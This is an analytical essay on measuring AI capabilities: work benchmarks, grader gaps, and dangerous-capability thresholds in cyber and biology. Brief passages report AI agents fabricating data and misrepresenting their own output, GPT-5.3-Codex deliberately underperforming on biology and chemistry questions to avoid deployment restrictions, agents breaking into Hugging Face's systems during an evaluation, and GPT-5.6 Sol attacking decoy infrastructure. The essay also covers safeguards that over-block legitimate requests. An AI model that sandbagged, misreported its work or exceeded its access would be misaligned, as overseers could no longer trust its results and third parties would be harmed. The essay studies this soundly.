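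### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval appeared, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI agent tested had completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. The team, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, considered organising the test around O\*NET but found it better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance work. They started instead from the 64 categories on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. They dropped categories that need physical presence (local photography), take a long time to show results (search-engine optimisation) or produce work that is hard to display in a web-based viewer (back-end programming). That left 43 categories, of which 23 appear in the final set.

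Most of the 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done, and the researchers bought the files from them. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. Projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's version passes.

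Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with a majority of three deciding. This is much higher than GDPval's 71%, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The evaluators may have been careful, but this level of agreement doesn't establish that they were reliable.

The best score had reached 4.17% by early 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects,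 its rate would have been 14.6%.

The agents' set-up changed along with the models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. For the 2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety doesn't separate the effect of the better models from that of the better set-up, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

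### Why the two scores were so far apart

In February 2026, the best AI systems scored 74% on one test of valuable digital work and 4% on another.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | O\*NET occupations, ranked by total pay | Upwork's categories of freelance work |
| Source of the items | Professionals wrote them | Mostly projects that freelancers had sold |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphic design |
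| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| First top score (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The length of the projects does not seem enough to explain the gap. A 29-hour project is about four times as long as a GDPval task. If completing it meant succeeding at four such tasks in a row, each with an independent 74% chance of success, the chance of completing the project would be 0.74⁴, or about 30%. Getting down to 4% would take almost eleven tasks in a row. The Center for AI Safety also found that, within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, although on GDPval they did do worse on longer tasks. The standard of success doesn't explain much either, since both tests count the AI's work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's.

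The most likely explanation is the kind of work being tested. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing, which language models do well, and note that AI systems in general are weaker at images, sound and video. Mazeika and colleagues set out to include the design and media work that earlier benchmarks had neglected. They also required that evaluators be able to view the results in a browser, which favoured such work further because a video is easier to display than a server program. Poor set-ups probably lowered the early scores too, though the team had improved the set-ups before the 4% result.

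Neither team had to make a mistake for the scores to differ this much. They drew different boundaries, and then both described what was inside as economically valuable work. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most such remote work was far beyond AI agents, while OpenAI announced that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts. Each conclusion fits the tasks in its own test. For a business with a share s of GDPval-like work and the rest like the Remote Labor Index, the expected success rate in February 2026 would have been roughly

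0.74s + 0.04(1 − s).

An accounting practice, with s near 1, should have expected about 74%, and an animation studio about 4%. The formula gives 39% for an even split. But there is no agreed value of s for "digital work" as a whole. O\*NET and the wage statistics describe people in regular occupations, while Upwork's categories describe what clients buy by the project.

Whoever decides which tasks a test includes can therefore change the headline score substantially without changing any grades. An employer can check the items to see which test, if either, resembles its own work. That check doesn't help a newspaper reader who wants to know how much office work AI can do.

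### Exposure and usage

Researchers also use O\*NET in studies that involve no testing, and people often quote the results as if they were test scores. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) assessed "exposure" by having people and GPT-4 read task descriptions and judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. It estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. Nobody carried out the tasks, so the figure was an informed forecast about the technology of its day.

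Usage studies examine what people do with AI. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to O\*NET's work activities. Such data show where people find AI worth trying. They are a poor guide to capability, because people may use a system for tasks it does badly, or avoid using it for tasks it does well if their employer forbids it. Market data are even less direct evidence of capability. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related freelance projects, but budgets don't show whether an agent could complete the projects.

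A test requires somebody to look at the system's output for a stated task. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index meet this condition. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also meets it, having collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on tasks derived from O\*NET.

### How much of the inventory has tests

An inventory can also reveal gaps in testing. Wang and colleagues gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and had a language model match a sample of 10,288 to O\*NET's job families and work activities. Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, received by far the most attention, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples were management tasks. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. They suggest that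 benchmark makers have favored work where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the classification by field of work and 85.4% of the classification by activity. These figures are generous because a category counts as covered if it has just one matching example. GDPval covered more of each classification than any other single benchmark.

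Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, found much lower coverage of activities. He assigned 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 generalised activities and found at least one for 24 of them, whereas Wang and colleagues' 85.4% corresponds to 35. The 17 activities without a benchmark were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, staffing, and coaching other people. The two results probably differ because Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks, including some from benchmarks for robots and for social interaction, while Hudson assigned whole language-model benchmarks according to what each mainly tests. Hudson's matching could also be generous, since he counts MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, as evidence for "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People".

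Hudson also objects to the advice that employers should test systems on their own work. Before a bank can run a new model on internal data, it has to complete security checks, supplier reviews and data agreements, and it can't do this for every model that comes out. He therefore uses public benchmarks, grouped by activity and then by area of banking, to draw up a shortlist, and keeps purpose-built tests for the models on it. This is sensible, but even a bank with a well-defined domain then relies on scores from outside that domain to decide which models to test.

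### What the graders check

Hua and colleagues found O\*NET's activity lists awkward for labelling benchmarks, so they made their own. They took the task statements for occupations that need at least medium preparation, removed those outside their scope, grouped the rest by computer and reviewed the groups by hand. This produced 18 activities covering 12,464 task statements.

| Activity | Statements | What it involves |
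|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | Drawing a supported conclusion from evidence |
| Administration | 1,517 | Planning and maintaining an organisation's resources |
| Design | 992 | Specifying a product, plan or system |
| Inspection | 963 | Checking something against rules or standards |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | Finding a fault and a remedy |
| Record-keeping | 882 | Creating, updating and retrieving official records |
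| Teaching | 814 | Helping someone learn |
| Procedure-execution | 735 | Carrying out a prescribed procedure |
| Representation | 615 | Speaking or acting for a client or organisation |
| Coordination | 603 | Fitting together people, timing and constraints |
| Creative-production | 543 | Making original media to a brief |
| Fabrication | 505 | Planning or supervising the making of physical things |
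| Appraisal | 453 | Grading or valuing something |
| Advising | 403 | Fitting a recommendation to a person or case |
| Investigation | 377 | Reconstructing what happened |
| Emergency-response | 212 | Stabilising an urgent incident |
| Self-study | 186 | Keeping one's own skills up to date |
| Rule-enforcement | 30 | Upholding rules of conduct |

The counts are numbers of statements, not of workers or hours. Reviewers had some trouble telling procedure-execution from record-keeping.

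Besides the activity, Hua and colleagues want benchmark makers to report the conditions of the test, the work product that the task requires, and the part of that product that the grader examines. To see how far the last two can differ, they read the test code for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of the 25, a system could alter data that it was supposed to copy or process faithfully and still pass every test.

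One of these tasks is to write a script that uploads a file of user records. Hua and colleagues wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third uploaded scrambled email addresses. All three passed all six tests, but failed when one check was added that compared the uploaded rows with the original file. In another task, a script passed all 14 tests even though it never opened the ticketing system, uploaded an empty table and reported that it had archived no tickets. Hua and colleagues call this kind of omission in the tests a gap because the task itself required the property that the tests didn't check. GDPval's graders don't check whether the grant tool would fit an agency's procedures for sign-off and archiving, but OpenAI never claimed that they did. That omission limits what a reader may conclude from the test, but it isn't a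 fault in the test.

The audit shows only what a system could get away with, but AI agents do sometimes invent data. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people and four agent set-ups on the same 16 tasks, and found that agents fabricated data to produce plausible results. Some agents that couldn't read the files they were given looked for other files to use instead. The Center for AI Safety reports something similar from a newer model, GPT-5.5. When asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom made from its own 3D model, it supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

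A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older agents. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough for choosing between two of them. But an error of that size could easily reverse the decision of an employer who uses a pass mark.

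### Work that no occupational list contains

An inventory of human jobs omits work that nobody does. For example, a company might want an AI system to reread all its past correspondence every night and flag any promise the company is about to break. No occupation includes this task because it would take too many people, so any weighting by wages or employment would give it zero weight. GDPval's method would also be hard to apply, since there would be no professional's version to compare with the system's. If AI is most valuable for work that was never worth paying people to do, tests built from occupations will miss much of its value.

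O\*NET has many statements about coordinating other people, but a list of tasks doesn't record how the tasks depend on one another. An accountant who prepares the adjusting entries may also prepare the annual accounts, and notice then that an entry was wrong. A test that supplies correct entries for the second task can't show whether a system would catch its own earlier mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues have some evidence that the supplied context helps. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that GPT-5 had to work out where to find data and how to approach the task, its results got worse. OpenAI concedes that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that someone can write down.

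Harmful uses are missing too. The task statement about finding weaknesses in security systems describes much of what a criminal hacker does, but O\*NET lists it as a service to the owner, with ratings from people who do it legally. Nobody surveys criminals about the importance and frequency of their tasks. Even if someone did, the resulting weights would not help a safety team, because a crime that one person attempts once in a decade can matter more than anything an occupation does daily. A team worried about such a crime has to start from the harm and work out which steps a person would need help with.

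## Turning a feared harm into a capability test

Because a safety team can't ask an AI system to carry out a real attack and then grade the result, it has to test something safer and argue that the result is evidence about the attack. The argument starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause a given harm, what broad steps they would take, and which step AI might make easier. The team looks for the step that stops most would-be attackers today, devises a harmless task that needs the same ability, and scores the system on it. If the score passes a stated level, called a capability threshold, the developer has to add safeguards.

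### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a new coding model in February, makes this kind of argument for cyber attacks. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious weaknesses in software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do large-scale damage or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill.

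| Link in the chain | OpenAI's version for cyber attacks |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Skilled groups run long campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale theft |
| Limiting step | Attackers need scarce experts, time and money |
| Proxy tasks | Hacking puzzles, flawed web applications and attacks on simulated networks |
| Score | The share of each that the model solves |
| Threshold | "High": the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks |
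| Safeguards | Refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and restricted access |

Testers concentrate on the limiting step because the chances of success at separate steps multiply. Suppose an attacker has to complete three steps, with chances of 90%, 80% and 1%. The whole attempt succeeds 0.72% of the time. Perfect help with the easiest step raises that to 0.8%, while help that takes the hardest step from 1% to 20% raises it to 14.4%, a twentyfold increase. A model could therefore score very well on a test of the easy step and barely increase the danger. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which real steps aren't. When one step stops being the main obstacle, another takes its place, so a threat model needs revision as systems improve.

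A safety team has no inventory like O\*NET to draw on. It can start from past incidents, but these show how people attacked before AI could help much, and they leave out whatever nobody has tried or noticed. Specialists have to fill the gap with judgement, and if they overlook a route, the team won't discover it from scores on the other routes. OpenAI's tests are also easier than reality on the routes it did choose. The hacking puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, the web applications leave out operating systems, and the simulated networks lack the defences and clutter of a well-protected real one. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

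Scoring also differs from the occupational case. An employer who hands over thousands of documents cares about average performance, whereas an attacker can often try again until something works. In OpenAI's simulated networks, a model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if it succeeds once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time. This rule would be a poor measure of average performance, but it suits attacks that are easy to retry.

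Retries aren't always cheap, because a failed attack may alert the defenders. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker shut out for good with probability d, then an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p = 30%), an attacker is certain to succeed eventually when nobody is watching (d = 0). The chance of eventual success falls to 46% if half of all failures get the attacker shut out, and to 30% if all of them do. Consistency therefore hardly matters unless someone is watching the network. To measure how reliably a model succeeds, OpenAI scores its web-application test on single attempts.

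Shortcuts also count differently in a test for a feared harm. If the answers to a bookkeeping test were left in an unlocked folder, an employer would have to throw out the results. In two of the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained secrets that a logging service had exposed by mistake. OpenAI treated this as realistic attacking skill and then closed the leaks. After that, the model solved one of the two scenarios in the intended way and failed the other.

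### Ruling a danger out, and ruling it in

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could give serious help with some attack. It tests an ability that the attack can't do without, so a dangerous model would pass 98% of the time. The ability has plenty of innocent uses, and half of all harmless models would pass as well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

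- after a failure: (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%;
- after a pass: (0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

The failure nearly removes the worry, but the pass less than doubles it. Easy proxies are useful for ruling out a danger because a model that can't manage the beginner's version of a step is unlikely to manage the real one. Passing a hard proxy is stronger evidence of danger because fewer harmless models pass it. But a safe test has to leave out the dangerous material or the live target, and what it leaves out may be what makes the harm infeasible.

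An easy proxy stops being informative once every new model passes it, because a pass then leaves the team at the 10% it started with. Benchmark makers call this saturation, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the risk evaluations for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic had to make judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risk was low. According to the same summary, the version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out at a threshold and more on assessing overall risk.

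A failure is convincing only if the testers got the best out of the model. If a clumsy set-up meant that a dangerous model passed just 70% of the time, a failure would still leave about a 6% chance that the model was dangerous, which is too high to dismiss. A model may also refuse to answer a biology question that it could have answered, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Or a model might do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings appear in OpenAI's card, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that in some cases its written reasoning explicitly discussed avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Counting refusals as successes would not catch deliberate wrong answers.

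### Treating a threshold as reached

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the hacking puzzles, and scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. It improved most on the simulated networks, passing 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. This made it the first model to clear OpenAI's "canary thresholds", or warning levels, on all three tests. OpenAI wrote that it was not certain the model had the capability, but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out.

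Readers can easily miss this distinction. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's announcement that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The article also quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model the first that "hits 'high'". Anyone who saw only the post would think the tests had established the capability.

Different tests could have kept GPT-5.3-Codex out of the High category. The model scored 72% on vulnerability challenges run by Irregular, a security company that OpenAI hired to test it independently. Two earlier models that OpenAI had not treated as High scored 75% and 80%, though Irregular did not run all three in the same set-up. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, branching attacks. The CyScenarioBench result is evidence that the model cannot automate whole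 operations against reasonably well-defended targets, which is one way to qualify as High. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which is the other way. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* accurately describes OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High as "a conservative deployment posture".

OpenAI still released the model, but the High label changed the terms of access. People who often used the model for risky kinds of security work had to verify their identity, and OpenAI monitored use and sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. OpenAI had already said that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'", so the test results probably did more to determine when the safeguards would apply than what they would be.

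Acting before the evidence is conclusive can be perfectly sensible. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

qL > C, or q > C/L.

If the loss is 100 times the cost of the safeguards, they are worth having at any probability above 1%. The team in the Bayesian example started at 10%, so it should have had safeguards before running the test. A pass would raise the probability to 18% and leave that decision unchanged, while a failure would lower it to 0.4% and justify dropping the safeguards. The test mattered to the decision because the model might have failed it, so it stops mattering once everyone expects every new model to pass.

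This reasoning is weak because nobody has a good estimate of L. If L is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any restriction, and no feasible test could bring q low enough. A developer that invokes precaution should therefore say what result would have changed its choice.

### Anthropic's two levels for biology and chemistry

Anthropic divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons, where the obstacle is a shortage of top specialists.

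Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic found it only modestly different from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2 had not improved, and they limited how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce experts. This is the stronger kind of evidence because the model failed at something the harm is supposed to require, though its strength depends on how hard the testers tried to get round those failures.

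The CB-1 judgement is much more like OpenAI's "High". In 2025, according to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help at a level it then called ASL-3, and applied the corresponding safeguards. It had tested whether the model helped people plan, had experts probe it, and asked it questions about virology and laboratory work. By September 2026 the safeguards were routine. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the ones it had applied to two earlier models, and deployed a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". The new CB-1 results supported continuing an existing policy. Anthropic might have relaxed that policy if the model had failed the tests, but nobody expected a stronger model to fail.

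The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the score. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of Anthropic's documents, reports that CB-2 used to cover assistance to expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the updates to the policy. But the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below CB-2.

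### A trial with 153 novices

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that models have far surpassed PhD holders on its private biology questions, which include experiment design and laboratory techniques. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.3-Codex were more mixed. Every model it compared beat the median expert at virology troubleshooting but fell short of the median expert at finding errors in common laboratory protocols. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. None of these questions shows whether a beginner could make an experiment work with a model's help.

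Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that scientists use to carry genes and that is not known to cause disease. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the filters worked.

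Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in the procedures.

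Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. It also shows how far performance in the laboratory can lag behind scores on question sets. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

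But the trial couldn't settle whether the models gave the moderate help its designers were looking for. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside both intervals. They calculate that, with so few completions, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An average over 153 people is also weak evidence about an unusually capable or persistent user, who may be the one a safety team worries about most.

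The participants are a fair match for the people in Anthropic's CB-1 threat model. About four in five were undergraduates, and a similar share came from scientific or technical fields. The work matched less closely, because nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts, and the participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. These differences made the work easier in some respects than it would be for an attacker, but the eight-week limit and the participants' limited skill with AI could have made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, even for the models they tested.

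The trial gave developers reason to doubt high scores on question sets, but it did not justify dropping their safeguards. It did not rule out a worryingly large effect for Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested. For Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared more than a year after the trial began, it provides a method and a baseline. Repeating the trial with current models, more participants and more time would be expensive, but a developer that wants to relax its CB-1 safeguards would need a similar study.

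### A simulated company network

Cyber attacks are easier to rehearse than biological ones because testers can simulate a computer network. AISI built a range, or practice network, called The Last Ones, in which taking over a fictional company requires 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take human professionals about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

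By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The earlier version had also finished it in three, but the improvement to six is weak evidence on its own. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

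Cooling Tower shows how a failure can mislead. The range simulates a network with industrial control equipment, and the April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the part the range was built to test, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI pointed this out at the time. It also found that models were still making progress when they reached their compute limit, so failure doesn't rule out success with more compute.

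Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so d in the earlier formula was zero. AISI also gave the models network access and told them to attack. It therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A model with a 30% success rate that can try ten times without consequences has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so the difference between three in ten and six in ten hardly matters for an unguarded network. Both figures could be far too high if the network is guarded.

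The people best placed to act on this result were those responsible for the unguarded networks. AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access, and keep proper logs. IoT Insider reports that the UK government warned businesses after the tests. The advice would have been sound anyway, but the tests made it more urgent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) recounts that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because it considered the model too powerful. The tests don't seem to have determined who could use it. An operator of a well-defended power grid learned less from the tests, and AISI says it is now building ranges with active defences.

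### From "cannot rule out" to a demonstration

OpenAI's level above High is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of capability for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

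On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further and designated the model Critical. Some of the evidence still came from proxies. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor as the company's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

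OpenAI then had experts assess Astra on real, well-protected software. The model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. This comes close to observing the dangerous step itself without harming anyone, and it is far better evidence than solved puzzles. Biologists can't run the equivalent test, because making a dangerous pathogen would itself be the harm. But the definition requires success against "many" systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the rest.

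OpenAI added most of the extra internal security in August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. The September designation affected access more than internal security. OpenAI still planned a general release, but reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI made these changes partly because of a break-in. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards during training. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls after the break-in even if Astra had scored poorly.

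The break-in also showed a limit of capability thresholds. No malicious user had asked for it, so the threat model needs to include what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when their assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra was the more capable attacker, so a capability score alone would have ranked it as more dangerous, even though it was less likely to attack unprompted in these tests.

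### The cost of precaution

Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new checks could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and organisations whose biological research runs into the filters can apply for verified access. In the model's card, Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a wider safety margin on cyber requests for now, while it works to reduce false alarms.

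These costs are the C in the inequality above, and a developer can lower them without changing the threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to its Fable 5 model by about 85%. The model continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests had been harmless, the change gave up little protection and greatly lowered C, which strengthens the case for keeping safeguards even when the evidence of danger is weak.

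Safeguards also have to be tested repeatedly to check that they work as intended, because a model's behaviour can change after launch. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign, that SecureBio now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Most models behaved steadily over the first month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%.

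## Whether a general capability quantity exists in the test data

Tests built for one employer or one threat don't show whether AI systems have a general capability. The finite-test-set argument couldn't settle that either, because the answer depends on whether systems that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on very different kinds. Researchers now have enough published benchmark scores to check this.

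### How far the rankings agree

For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI calculated a rank correlation across the models that had taken both. The correlation is 1 if the two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Its headline figures are a median of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories, though its notes on method swap the two, apparently by mistake.

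Squaring the correlation between two sets of ranks gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Since 0.68² is about 0.46, models' ranks on one kind of test typically account for about 46% of the variation in their ranks on another kind. For two tests of the same kind, the figure is 62%.

Suppose a buyer has to choose between two models picked at random, and has seen only their scores on the wrong kind of test. If scores on both kinds of test follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring model will also be better at the buyer's kind of task about 75% of the time. A test of the right kind raises that only to about 80%, while tossing a coin would give 50%. But a buyer with a pass mark, like the firm that needed 90% of its summaries to be correct, learns little from ranks, because the better of two models may still fail.

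Epoch warns that some of its benchmark pairs had few models in common, with a minimum of five. If two tests ranked five models at random, their correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs varies less by chance, but the correlation from any single pair with so few shared models is weak evidence.

Its other caveat is more serious. Models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Suppose that among models released in the same month, two tests correlate at only 0.3. Now pool the models of several years, during which general progress has added to both tests a shared variance three times as large as the variance within a month. The correlation in the pooled data is

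(3 + 0.3) / (3 + 1) ≈ 0.83.

For someone choosing among this month's models, the correlation between the two tests would still be 0.3, so one test would account for 9% of the variation in the other.

### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all the weights in the first component are positive, a model that scores high on it tends to do well on everything. Psychologists found this pattern in human test scores in 1904 and called the common dimension a general factor. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores.

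The size of the first component follows almost directly from the correlations. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, and each has the same variance, the first component's share of the total is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks and a first component that explained 79.4% of the variance. The first component would explain 1/12 of the variance, or about 8%, if the twelve tests were unrelated, and about 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79. Its large share therefore mostly restates the average correlation and doesn't count as a second piece of evidence for a general capability.

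In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and of similar size. The data had more gaps than Zhu's, which Epoch filled with estimates from similar models. The second component was hardly larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

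### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

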